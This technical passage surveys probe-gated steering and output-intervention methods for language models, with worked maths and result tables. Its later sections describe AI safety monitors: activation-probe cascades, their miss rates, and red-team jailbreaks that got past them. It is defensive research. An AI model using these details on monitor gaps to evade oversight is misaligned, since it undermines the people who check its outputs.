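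1. Run 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences through the unsteered model and average the hidden states over each sentence.
2. Reduce the averages to their five main principal components.
3. Train a logistic regression to tell the two sets apart, and use its output probability as g.
4. Merge the second and third steps into a single weight vector, so that each gate value requires only one dot product.

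The researchers average the hidden states over each sentence because the labels apply to whole sentences, and an offensive sentence may begin harmlessly. Reducing the averages to five components limits overfitting, a serious risk with only 64 examples. However, the gate scores single tokens, whose hidden states vary more than sentence averages do, so its output for one token may be more extreme than the evidence justifies. The researchers still found the scores well calibrated on held-out toxicity data.

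The harmless sentences form a control set, made up of examples that the gate should leave unedited. It can differ from the target set, which contains examples of the output the edit should produce. In one demonstration, steering was meant to stop the model from mentioning bananas, and the target set consisted of refusals. The control set matched the banana sentences in form, with "The scientific name for the domestic cat is Felis catus" as the counterpart of a sentence about the banana plant. Without a gate, steering turned the opening of a fairy tale into computer code or a passage about an ancient Chinese text. With DSAS, the story continued normally even at twice the strength. On a banana prompt, the gated versions avoided the word, but one continued a story about a hungry monkey with text about numbered files.

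The main test measured how often replies to provocative prompts were toxic. For each method, the table shows the lowest toxicity rate among the strengths that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam by at most 3%.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50% | 18.53% | 29.39% |
| Contrastive addition | 13.67% | 4.51% | 14.19% |
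| Contrastive addition with DSAS | 8.64% | 3.48% | 9.79% |
| CAST | 11.46% | 14.07% | 11.13% |
| LinEAS | 9.78% | 6.50% | 15.57% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98% | 2.26% | 12.80% |

DSAS improved both edits in all three models. CAST did better than ungated addition in the two Qwen models and much worse in Gemma.

The gate helps by allowing stronger edits. At the standard strength, adding DSAS slightly raised toxicity because some tokens received less steering. But it also reduced the damage to ordinary text, so the developer could increase the strength further before reaching the limits.

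These results don't show that the gate finds the right moments within a reply. The toxicity test used provocative prompts, while the capability tests used encyclopaedia sentences and exam questions. A gate that only told these kinds of text apart could also do well. DSAS probably learned more than this distinction, since the control sentences came from the same collection as the toxic ones, but the test can't measure how much more.

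### GAPS: choosing coordinates as well as tokens

When the CAST or DSAS gate opens, the edit changes every coordinate of the hidden state. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two filters that restrict the edit to some coordinates:

h ← h + α·g(h)·(m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Each filter m is a list of zeros and ones, so the program changes a coordinate only if both filters have a one there. The gate g can come from CAST or DSAS.

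The first filter, m_sep, is fixed in advance. It treats each coordinate as a probe and calculates its AUROC on unwanted and desirable examples. A coordinate passes if its AUROC is more than seven standard errors from 0.5, with the standard error taken from the earlier formula for chance-level scores. With 700 examples per class, the AUROC has to be below 0.39 or above 0.61. The toxicity experiments used 5,000 per class, which narrows the excluded range to about 0.46 to 0.54. The filter therefore removes coordinates whose signal could be due to chance but keeps many with weak signals.

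The second filter, m_post, depends on the current token. It fits one bell curve to a coordinate's values on unwanted examples and another to its values on desirable ones. By Bayes' rule with equal prior odds, the probability that the current value x comes from the unwanted class is:

P(unwanted | x) = p(x | unwanted) / (p(x | unwanted) + p(x | desirable))

The program changes the coordinate only if the probability that it is unwanted exceeds one half. If unwanted values have a mean of 3 and desirable values a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, the boundary is at 2. The program would then change a coordinate of 2.5 but not one of 1.5.

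Unequal spreads can make this filter push a coordinate the wrong way. Suppose the unwanted values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the desirable ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The unwanted density is higher above 1.18 and, because it is wider, also below −1.85. The steering vector points from the unwanted mean to the desirable one, so it lowers the coordinate. A value of −2 would pass the filter and move further from the desirable mean. How often this happens depends on how much the spreads differ in real models.

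Fereidouni and colleagues tested the filters under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU, except that they scored MMLU by the probability the model assigned to the correct option. The table shows the percentage of toxic replies.

| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with fixed filter | 2.06% | 3.18% |
| DSAS with token-by-token filter | 1.26% | 1.86% |
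| DSAS with both filters (GAPS) | 0.48% | 2.32% |

Most of the improvement came from the filter that checks the current value. It beat the fixed filter in seven of eight combinations of model, gate and task. In all eight, it also beat a simpler rule that changed a coordinate whenever its value was typical of unwanted text, even if that value was just as typical of desirable text. Adding the fixed filter helped in Gemma but slightly raised toxicity in Qwen.

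The 0.48% is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off of seven standard errors using the same model and task. However, cut-offs from five to nine gave between 0.40% and 0.70%, so this choice can't explain the gap between 0.48% and the 3.52% for DSAS alone. Out of 5,000 replies, 24 were toxic, compared with 176 for DSAS alone.

### The random-gate test

Comparing a gated method with constant steering doesn't show whether the gate opens on the right tokens. Any gate that leaves some tokens unsteered, even one that opens at random, reduces the damage from steering, and a higher strength may then make up for the lost effect.

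A fair control for a probe gate is therefore a gate that opens at random at the same rate. If the probe gate steers 20% of tokens, the control steers each token with a probability of 0.2, using the same vector, layer and strength. Any remaining difference in results comes from which tokens each gate selects. For a continuous gate such as DSAS, a developer could shuffle the gate values among the tokens.

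Random gates take so little work that they can serve as a method in their own right. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) proposes steering each token with a fixed probability p, which trades the strength of the effect against fluency. A second version makes one random decision per text and steers either all or none of the first few prompt tokens. A probe gate has to beat random gates to justify the extra work of labelling data and training a probe.

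The opposite test keeps the gate and replaces the steering vector. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) did this for AI agent failures that would have required a person to step in. In a Qwen model, gated steering with the direction for the behaviour prevented most of these interventions, while two control directions under the same gate had no effect. In another model, a control direction for writing style scored 89% on the paper's measure of reduced interventions, compared with 63% for the behaviour's direction. The paper concludes that the method's selectivity comes from the gate and that developers should test several directions in each model.

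### CLABS: spending a fixed budget

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) base their method in *Right Token, Right Time* on the matched comparison. They fix the share of tokens that the program may steer and ask how best to use that share.

The simpler gate, CFP, projects each hidden state onto the steering direction to measure how closely it matches the desired behaviour, then steers the tokens that match least. Because it scores one token at a time, it can't distinguish a brief drop in the match from a long drift away from the behaviour.

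The second gate, CLABS, adds a memory of recent tokens. It borrows from proportional–integral control, a standard engineering technique used in thermostats and cruise control. The program first rescales the projection into standard deviations from its usual value, which gives an alignment ŝ. It then calculates the shortfall from a target s*, a running average of recent shortfalls, and the probability of steering the current token:

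e_t = s* − ŝ_t

ē_t = (1 − β)·ē_{t−1} + β·e_t

p_t = p₀ + κ_p·e_t + κ_i·ē_t, limited to the range 0 to 1

The proportional term κ_p·e_t responds to the current token, and the integral term κ_i·ē_t responds to a persistent shortfall. In the experiments, κ_p was 1, κ_i was 0.2, and s* was 0.75. β was also 0.2, so the memory covered roughly the last five tokens. The constant p₀ sets the average rate of steering.

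For example, suppose p₀ is 0.1 and the current shortfall is 0.25. If the running average was 0.5 before this token, it becomes 0.45, and the program steers with a probability of 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.44. If the average was −0.5 because recent tokens had exceeded the target, it becomes −0.35, and the probability is 0.28. The program is therefore more likely to steer after a stretch of poor alignment, even when the current shortfall is the same. With these settings, the running average increases the response to a steady shortfall by up to 20%, but by only about 2% if the error changes sign at every token.

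### When the feedback loop is stable

A gate that reads the model's state and then changes it forms a feedback loop, which can overshoot. Eshraghi and colleagues analyse this with a linear model of how alignment changes from one token to the next:

ŝ_{t+1} = φ·ŝ_t + (1 − φ)·B + G·m_t + noise

m_t is 1 if the program steers token t and 0 otherwise. B is the average alignment without steering, φ is the share of the current alignment that carries over to the next token, and G is the amount by which steering one token raises the alignment of the next.

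With only the proportional term, the alignment's deviation from its long-run average changes by a factor of φ − Gκ_p with each token. If φ = 0.8, G = 0.3 and κ_p = 1, this factor is 0.5, so the deviation halves with each token. If G were 2, the factor would be −1.2, so each correction would overshoot the average and leave the alignment 20% further from it than before.

For the full controller, Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the average alignment settles down if:

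0 ≤ φ − Gκ_p < 1 and Gκ_i < (2 − β)(1 + φ − Gκ_p)/β

With the paper's settings, the first condition reduces to G ≤ φ, and the second holds whenever the first does. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates them slightly may still be stable.

The integral term reduces the final shortfall but doesn't eliminate it. In the stable example, if the target is one standard deviation above the unsteered average and p₀ is 0.1, the shortfall settles at 0.34 without the integral term and at 0.30 with it. The integral term here is a running average from which old errors fade, so with a steady shortfall it equals that shortfall and acts like a slightly larger proportional term. In many other control systems, the integral keeps growing until the error is gone.

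The linear model assumes that p_t stays strictly between 0 and 1. However, κ_p is 1 and the alignment has a standard deviation of about 1. If the alignment is normally distributed with a similar spread under steering, the formula would give a value in that range for at most about 38% of tokens. At the other tokens, p_t is limited to 0 or 1, so the proof doesn't apply.

More importantly, the linear model can't explain why one gate should beat another. In it, steering has the same effect on every token, so the long-run average alignment is B + G·p/(1 − φ), where p is the share of tokens steered, and all gates that steer the same share do equally well. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the benefit of a good gate to differences between tokens, which only experiments can measure.

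### Results at matched budgets

The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and aimed to reduce toxicity and to make neutral text sound fearful or sad. All gates used the same vector, layer and strength, and each steered a share of tokens within four percentage points of its budget.

CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour more than the other budgeted gates in all six combinations of model and goal. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of the random gate, while gates that steered where the model was uncertain about the next token did no better than random. For the two emotions, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of constant steering while steering about half the tokens.

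A separate test on Gemma compared the parts of CLABS, with every version steering half the tokens. Unsteered text had a perplexity of 8.4.

| Gate | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random, constant probability | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Integral term only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Proportional term only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both terms (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Three-quarters of the gain over the random gate came from reading the current token. The memory added 0.03, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.02 across the three runs. Eshraghi and colleagues recommend CFP as a simpler and competitive choice for larger budgets.

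The comparison matches the number of steered tokens, but the edits can differ in size. After each edit, the program restricts the state's component along the steering vector to between 0 and 40. In the toxicity test on Gemma, the edit subtracts 35. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a component of 38 falls by 35, while a component of 5 falls only to 0. CFP and CLABS favour tokens with large toxic components, so they probably make larger edits than the random gate. This may explain part of their advantage, although larger edits alone wouldn't explain why their text was also more fluent. A stricter comparison would also match the total size of the edits.

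### A probe gate that did not beat random skipping

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortens the reasoning of Qwen3 models by adding, at paragraph breaks, a vector that makes them less likely to recheck their work. On hard maths problems, this lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, possibly because some of the suppressed checks would have corrected mistakes. Vitenko therefore tried to leave the useful checks alone, but when tested against a random gate, the probe did worse.

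To label the checks, Vitenko stopped the model before and after each one and made it answer. A check was useful if the answer changed from wrong to right, and redundant if a right answer stayed the same. Only 1.8% of 43,539 checks were useful, while 41% were redundant. In most of the others, the answer was wrong both before and after.

A linear probe then predicted at each paragraph break whether a useful check was about to start. Its AUROC was 0.84 on held-out questions. When its score was high enough to rank in the top 10% of scores on unsteered text, the program skipped steering at that break and the next three, which left about 28% of breaks unsteered. The control skipped random blocks of four breaks at a rate that left about the same share unsteered. Both versions answered the same 400 hard problems four times each.

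| Measure | Probe gate | Random skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.75% | 87.75% |
| Tokens saved | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Useful checks per attempt | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Redundant checks per attempt | 7.60 | 2.91 |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2.7 to +0.6 percentage points. The difference in tokens saved is clear. The probe gate made the reasoning longer without a measurable gain in accuracy.

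The probe found useful checks more often than chance, catching 37% of them on unsteered text while flagging 10% of breaks. But useful checks followed only about 0.5% of breaks, so by these figures about 2% of its flags were correct. Each flag also suspended steering for four breaks, often at the start of a long run of doubt, which then continued. The gate kept twice as many useful checks as random skipping, but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones.

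An AUROC of 0.84 therefore didn't make the probe a useful gate. Steering at every break left 0.115 useful checks per attempt, and the gate kept about four times as many. That result would have looked better than it was without the random control, which showed that skipping steering at random also kept twice as many useful checks as steering at every break.

### When steering changes the probe's readings

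Developers usually train a probe on an unsteered model, but when the probe gates steering during generation, it reads hidden states that earlier edits have changed. These edits can affect its reading in three ways. An edit at an earlier layer changes the state that reaches the probe, later tokens attend to edited states, and steering changes the words the model processes next.

Steering can change how often a gate opens. In the VERS test, the probe's threshold flagged 10% of breaks on unsteered text and 12.1% during steering. The rate can also fall. In CFP and CLABS, steering a token improves the alignment of later ones, so a gate calibrated on unsteered text would open less often than planned. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore calibrate every gate with steering on and then measure its actual rate on new prompts.

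Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that the mismatch is largely harmless in DSAS. If edits at earlier layers have moved a state away from the toxic examples, the next gate returns a lower value and the program steers less. They also measured all their results with steering on, so the toxicity figures already include any harm from the mismatch.

As a further check, they trained the gate and a LinEAS edit together, using toxic examples already steered at earlier layers. The training loss pushes toxic examples to resemble harmless ones and penalises any change to the control examples. Without this penalty, the gate learned to stay almost fully open for every token. They tried the jointly trained gate with the original sigmoid and with ReLU, which turns negative scores into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The table shows the percentage of toxic replies.

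| Gate for LinEAS | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 3.98% | 2.26% | 12.80% |
| Trained jointly, sigmoid | 6.11% | 0.91% | 14.83% |
| Trained jointly, ReLU | 5.18% | 1.64% | 12.89% |

Joint training did better in Gemma and worse in both Qwen models, which suggests that the mismatch did little harm in these tests. But joint training also changed the edit and dropped the reduction to five components, so the results don't isolate the effect of the mismatch. The argument that the gate corrects itself also depends on a lower score meaning less toxic text. Steering can lower the score without changing the behaviour, as with the smallest edit in the previous section, and the gate would then close too early.

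CFP and CLABS avoid part of the problem by reading the state before the edit at the same layer. Edits to earlier tokens can still affect the reading through attention, but this effect may be small when the edits are sparse. Vitenko reran 789 steered answers with the same text but without the edits, and 99.1% of the token probabilities changed by less than 20%. Those edits were at paragraph breaks, and a gate that steers every second token could have a larger effect.

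A developer can prevent the edits from directly changing the hidden states the probe reads by also running the text through an unsteered copy of the model and applying the probe there. This roughly doubles the computation, and the copy still processes words that the steered model chose. The most direct way to check the probe is to label a sample of steered replies and measure its recall and false positive rate on them.

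## Changing token probabilities or rewriting text

A gate can also trigger a change to the output instead of the hidden states. The program can shift the next-token probabilities, choose among several continuations, delete and rewrite text, or pause while another classifier checks the reply. These methods avoid pushing hidden states into regions that didn't occur in training, which is one way steering vectors produce gibberish, but the program can only choose among continuations the model generates.

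### Penalising recent tokens

CF-HoT, the repetition controller with the 125× separation ratio, lowers logits. In the code that LoganResearch publishes, each round has four steps:

1. Run the model on the text so far and compute the probe's risk score, between 0 and 1.
2. If the risk is 0.1 or less, leave the logits alone.
3. Otherwise, subtract 3 × risk from the logit of every distinct token among the last 32.
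4. Divide all logits by the temperature, 0.8, and draw the next token.

A risk of 0.95 subtracts 2.85 from a recent token's logit. At a temperature of 0.8, this multiplies the token's odds against the unpenalised tokens by e^(−2.85/0.8), or about 0.03. If a recent token had a probability of 90% and tokens from outside the window shared the other 10%, its probability drops to 20%. A token at 99% drops only to 74%, so a well-established loop can survive for a few tokens. At 74% per token, the loop would last ten more tokens about 5% of the time.

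The rule penalises "the", commas and full stops as well as the looping phrase. If "the" has a probability of 60% and words not used recently share the rest, the penalty cuts that probability to 4%. The window also includes text from the prompt. LoganResearch's sample prompt asks for an essay on the nature of consciousness, so if the gate opens at the start of the essay, the rule makes the word "consciousness" less likely.

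If the probe did learn the 32-token label, ordinary commas would often open the gate, and the adaptive penalty would be nearly constant.

We can't tell from the reported fall in repetition whether the timing of the penalty matters. Part of the fall could also come from the adapter that the published code loads, if the baseline ran without it. A fair test would load the adapter in every condition and include both the constant penalty proposed earlier and a penalty applied equally often but at random tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues used this kind of random control for their steering gates.

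### Scoring candidate tokens

The program can list unwanted tokens in advance to prevent repetition, but to prevent toxicity it has to work out which candidates would make the text toxic. PPLM, the 2019 method described earlier, needed a backward pass for every token. In *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) also train a classifier on the model's own representations, but they use it to adjust the token probabilities directly. Their method is called self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA).

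The classifier is a whitened difference of means, fitted to the last-token hidden states of about two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. At each step, SASA appends each plausible candidate token i to the text and computes the resulting hidden state h_i. It then measures how far h_i lies from the boundary between the classes, with positive values on the non-toxic side:

m_i = w·(h_i − c) / ‖w‖

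Here c is the midpoint between the two class means. A softmax turns these margins into weights π_i that add up to 1, and SASA adds a multiple of each weight to the candidate's logit:

z′_i = z_i + β·π_i

This rule follows from a trade-off. Suppose the new probabilities p should favour candidates with high weights but stay close to the original probabilities q. SASA maximises:

Σ p_i π_i − (1/β) Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i)

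The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if p equals q and grows as they differ more. At the maximum, π_i − (1/β)(ln(p_i/q_i) + 1) must be the same for every token, because otherwise moving a little probability from one token to another would increase the total. Solving for p_i gives a value proportional to q_i·e^(βπ_i), which is the same distribution that results from adding βπ_i to each token's logit.

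In the earlier invented example, "brilliant" had a logit of 2 and two blander words had logits of 1 and 0. If a flattery classifier gave these three words margins of −1, 1 and 1, their weights would be 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. With β = 5, the probability of "brilliant" would fall from 0.67 to 0.21. In a real example from Ko and colleagues, SASA cuts the probability of "die" from 0.03 to 0.003 after a hostile message ending in "I wish you".

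SASA has no threshold, so a large β can reorder candidates even when all of them are harmless. If all candidates have the same margin, the probabilities don't change. But suppose 19 of 20 candidates have equal margins and the last one's margin is 0.1 higher. With β = 500, the largest value in the experiments, the last candidate's odds against each of the others rise about 14-fold, even if all 20 are far from the toxic side.

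The table shows results for Llama-2-7b on prompts chosen because they tend to produce toxic text. Toxicity is the highest score among 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, averaged over prompts. RAD is an earlier method that scores candidates with a separate reward model.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.87 | 5.3 |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.48 | 7.3 |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.62 | 6.8 |
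| SASA, β = 500 | 0.43 | 7.2 |
| SASA, β = 500, with 403 banned words | 0.18 | 19.7 |

SASA did slightly better than RAD and didn't need a second model. Generation took 3.1 hours with SASA, 2.9 without steering and 5.6 with RAD, though the code was unoptimised. Banning words lowered toxicity much further but nearly tripled perplexity. On ordinary prompts with GPT-2 Large, SASA's advantage was less clear, because its lowest toxicity (0.08, against 0.11 for RAD) came with a higher perplexity (12.1 against 10.1).

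PPLM's published scores on those ordinary prompts are worse than the unmodified GPT-2 Large's for both toxicity (0.38 versus 0.33) and perplexity (33 versus 7). However, Ko and colleagues took PPLM's scores from earlier work, and the toxicity scorer may have changed since then.

### Choosing among sentences

SASA evaluates only one token ahead, so it can miss an insult that begins with a harmless word. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, choose between whole sentences instead. Their method samples several candidates for the next sentence, scores each with a probe that predicts how the reply will end, keeps the best and repeats.

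To label the training data, they cut each reply after every sentence, had the model finish it ten times from each cut, and used the share of endings that showed the behaviour as the label. Linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each sentence predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour is already visible, were much less accurate early in the reasoning.

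Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent future and past behaviour differently. This agrees with the finding in an earlier section that the best steering vectors come from text just before the behaviour. But the final-answer probes were not trained on reasoning text, so the change of style could also explain part of their poor performance.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, choosing sentences cut the share of short-sighted choices about rewards from 46% to 5%. When the program favoured such choices, the share rose to 89%. Steering with a difference-of-means vector raised perplexity in 9 of 12 tests on this model, while choosing sentences raised it in one. In gpt-oss-20b, the vector broke almost every reply in the tests of refusal, prompt injection and wealth-seeking, but choosing sentences still worked. The vector usually had the stronger effect in QwQ-32B, the largest model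 tested.

Choosing between candidate sentences only helps if at least one of them is good. If each of five candidates independently has a 50% chance of leading to the unwanted behaviour, all five will do so only 3% of the time, but if each has a 95% chance, this rises to 77%. This may be why the method only reduced compliance with injected instructions in Qwen3-14B from 79% to 73%. The program also has to generate several sentences for each one it keeps.

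### Changing the sampling settings

A program can respond to an alarm by sampling more conservatively. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a lower temperature favours the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in descending order of probability until their total probability reaches p.

LoganResearch's later collection of probes includes a chat program that adjusts its sampling settings based on probe scores. Normally the temperature is 0.7 and top-p is 0.95. If a probe for shallow or vague text scores above 0.6, the program lowers the temperature to 0.5 and top-p to 0.85.

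Conservative sampling can reinforce the behaviour that set off the alarm. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the normal settings give "brilliant" a probability of 81% and drop the least likely word. After an alarm, the probability of "brilliant" is 87%, which exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.85, so both alternatives are removed and the model is certain to flatter the user. Lower settings would also reinforce a repetition loop, because the next repeated token is usually the most likely one. They should help only when unlikely tokens cause the problem, as in a sudden slip into nonsense.

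LoganResearch's evidence is a conversation in which the replies from Falcon-Mamba, one of the supported models, included a mention of the "depth and vagueness" of its reasoning while the program made 37 corrections. The page does not compare the depth or specificity of replies with and without the change in settings.

### Backtracking

A model has often already written a false statement by the time a probe detects it. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, FASB, that goes back and rewrites the text. After every token, FASB averages the scores of probes on 24 attention heads to estimate the probability that the answer is untruthful. If the estimate passes a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5, FASB deletes the last ten tokens and generates them again. It steers those heads from that point to the end of the reply, more strongly when the estimate is higher.

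Cheng and colleagues tested variants with Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones.

| Variant | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Steer every answer at a fixed strength | 76.1 |
| Decide from the question alone | 72.6 |
| Steer after an alarm, without going back | 62.1 |
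| Go back, with strength based on the score (FASB) | 80.6 |
| Go back, with fixed strength | 82.1 |

Without backtracking, steering was worse than not steering. Adapting the steering strength to the probe's score didn't help with written answers, though it did help on the multiple-choice version. FASB raised the share of truthful answers from 67% to 94%, but the share of informative answers fell from more than 99% to 86%, so some of the gain came from uninformative answers.

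The ablation doesn't include a version that goes back and samples again without steering. If the program always picks the most likely token, the model will write the same ten tokens again unless something else changes. With random sampling, a second attempt might be enough. Testing this version would show how much of the gain comes from steering and how much from the second attempt.

Backtracking also conflicts with showing text as the model writes it. A chat program would have to either hold back at least ten tokens (a delay of 0.2 seconds at 50 tokens per second) or delete words the user has already seen. It would also need a limit on retries in case the probe keeps firing on the new text.

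### Pausing for a second check

Large AI companies use probes mainly to decide which replies need a closer look. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "activation classifiers" in two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. If the hidden states suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check runs, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue. The classifiers also help flag conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity for a second model, a "safety reasoner" that decides whether to block.

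OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. These figures measure the whole system, including the older topic classifiers and the safety reasoner. The card gives no recall for the activation classifiers alone and no false positive rate for the system, though OpenAI acknowledges that the cybersecurity safeguards can hinder harmless users. In every round of testing, human testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks, often within hours, that got past the safeguards on many cybersecurity requests.

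Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic system in which a linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states throughout every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier) to decide whether to refuse. In the month-long shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and would have refused all of it if it had blocked replies by itself at that threshold. The full system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges that the probe flagged.

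The second stage checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses. If the probe flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage refuses 95% of those, the system refuses about 93% of harmful exchanges. A developer therefore sets the probe's threshold low and relies on the second stage to keep refusals rare.

| Figure from Cunningham and colleagues | What it measures |
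|---|---|
| About 1.4% of harmful replies got through in some 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attack tests | The probe alone, on Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 5.5% of traffic escalated | The probe alone, at its production threshold |
| 0.05% of traffic refused | The whole system |
| One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attack attempts | The whole system |

On the stored attacks, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier when each refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two combined did better than either alone, partly because their errors overlapped less than those of two language-model classifiers. The team chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

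The attackers who wrote the stored exchanges were not trying to fool this probe. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. But in an earlier post on probes as low-compute monitors, Anthropic recommended testing against attackers who adapt to the defence before trusting such results.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the complete system. They found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, a lower rate than the 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation, but the numbers are small. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

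### Delay, reversibility and false alarms

| Intervention | Delay | What the program can undo | Harm from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise recent tokens | Almost none | The penalty can end at the next token, but the chosen word stays | An awkward word |
| Score candidate tokens | 7% more time for Llama-2-7b, 38% for GPT-2 Large | The adjustment can end at the next token, but the chosen word stays | A less natural word |
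| Choose among sentences | Several sentences generated for each one kept | Rejected sentences, before the user sees them | A different sentence that the model might have written anyway |
| Change sampling settings | None | The settings can revert, but the text stays | Less varied text |
| Backtrack (FASB) | Ten extra tokens per alarm, plus a buffer | The last ten tokens | Steering for the rest of the reply |
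| Pause for a second check | The length of the check, for flagged replies only | The pause, since a cleared reply continues unchanged | A short wait, or a blocked reply if the check is also wrong |

The same probe can therefore need a different threshold for each intervention. In the earlier calculation, a false positive rate of 0.1% per token caused at least one false alarm in 39% of harmless 500-token replies. With a token penalty, most of those replies would have one or two words drawn from altered probabilities. With a pause, the user would wait briefly and then get the original text. FASB would steer the rest of each reply, and a probe that could block replies on its own would block them all.

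## Testing whether the probe's direction controls the behaviour

A developer can make three claims about a probe's direction, and each needs its own test. The direction detects the behaviour if scores along it separate replies that show the behaviour from replies that don't. It is sufficient to change the behaviour if pushing hidden states along it makes the behaviour more or less common. It is necessary for the behaviour if removing it from the hidden states stops the behaviour.

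### A direction that only correlates

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, (x, y, z), and the model flatters the user whenever x + z is above zero. In the developer's data, flattering replies have the state (2, 1, 0) and honest ones have (−2, −1, 0). The number y is correlated with flattery, as exclamation marks might be, but the later layers don't use it.

| Direction | Detects flattery | Pushing along it stops flattery | Removing it stops flattery |
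|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), which the model uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0), which only correlates | Yes | No | No |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0), a mixture of the two | Yes | Yes | No |
| (0, 0, 1), which never varies in the data | No | Yes | No |

Suppose a model flatters when x, the first coordinate of its hidden state, is positive. A probe could easily learn the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which mixes x with the second coordinate and gives flattering states a score of 2 and honest ones −2. Pushing the flattering state (2, 1, 0) by −4 along this direction moves it to (−0.4, −2.2, 0), and the flattery stops because x is now negative. Removing the state's component along the direction instead gives (0.8, −0.6, 0), where x is still positive, so the model still flatters. A strong enough push works along any direction that overlaps with the one the model uses, but removing a direction that only partly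 overlaps takes away only part of x.

Removing a direction can also change the behaviour when adding it does not. For example, if a model's refusals require both a signal that the input is a request and a signal that it is harmful, removing either signal stops the refusals, but adding only one doesn't cause them.

The results of both tests apply only to the conditions the developer tested. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, another feature may take over the removed feature's role on different inputs. An added vector may also bypass the computation that normally produces the signal, so successful steering doesn't show how the behaviour arises without steering.

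### Running the tests

To test sufficiency, a developer generates replies at several positive and negative steering strengths and counts how often the behaviour occurs. If the direction controls the behaviour, one sign should make it more common and the other less common, and the effect should grow with strength until the text breaks down. Testing only one sign is risky because any large push can disrupt a complicated behaviour. *Many Are My Names* (2026) recommends testing both signs because the two ends of a direction can also have seemingly unrelated effects. For example, some features for narrative text brought out the assistant persona when steered negatively.

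Three control directions, each with a push of the same size, rule out different explanations:

- **A random direction** shows how much any push of that size changes the behaviour.
- **An orthogonal direction** is at right angles to the probe's. With 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is already almost orthogonal (its cosine with the probe's direction is typically about 0.016), so this control adds most if it represents something else, such as writing style.
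- **The same direction at the wrong layer** shows whether the effect depends on where the model uses the direction.

Ablation needs a different kind of matching because it removes whatever component the hidden state has along a direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the state's length, so removing it changes very little. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) therefore also removed random directions along which the hidden states varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Removing these directions never eliminated more than 0.4% of the models' above-chance accuracy, so the larger losses from removing a probe's direction were specific to that direction.

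An ablation result should include a confidence interval for the change in the behaviour's frequency. If the behaviour occurs in about half of replies, 50 replies with ablation and 50 without give a 95% interval of roughly ±20 percentage points. With 400 of each, it is about ±7 points. To show that the direction has no meaningful effect, the whole interval must lie within a range that the developer has decided in advance is too small to matter. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because it may also include large changes.

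### What ablation can miss

A hidden state can store the same information twice. In Jiang's simplest example, the hidden state is (y, y), where y is a label, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe can still read y from the second. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first coordinate and doesn't change if it uses the second. The hidden state still contains y in both cases, so the ablation can't show whether the model needs y.

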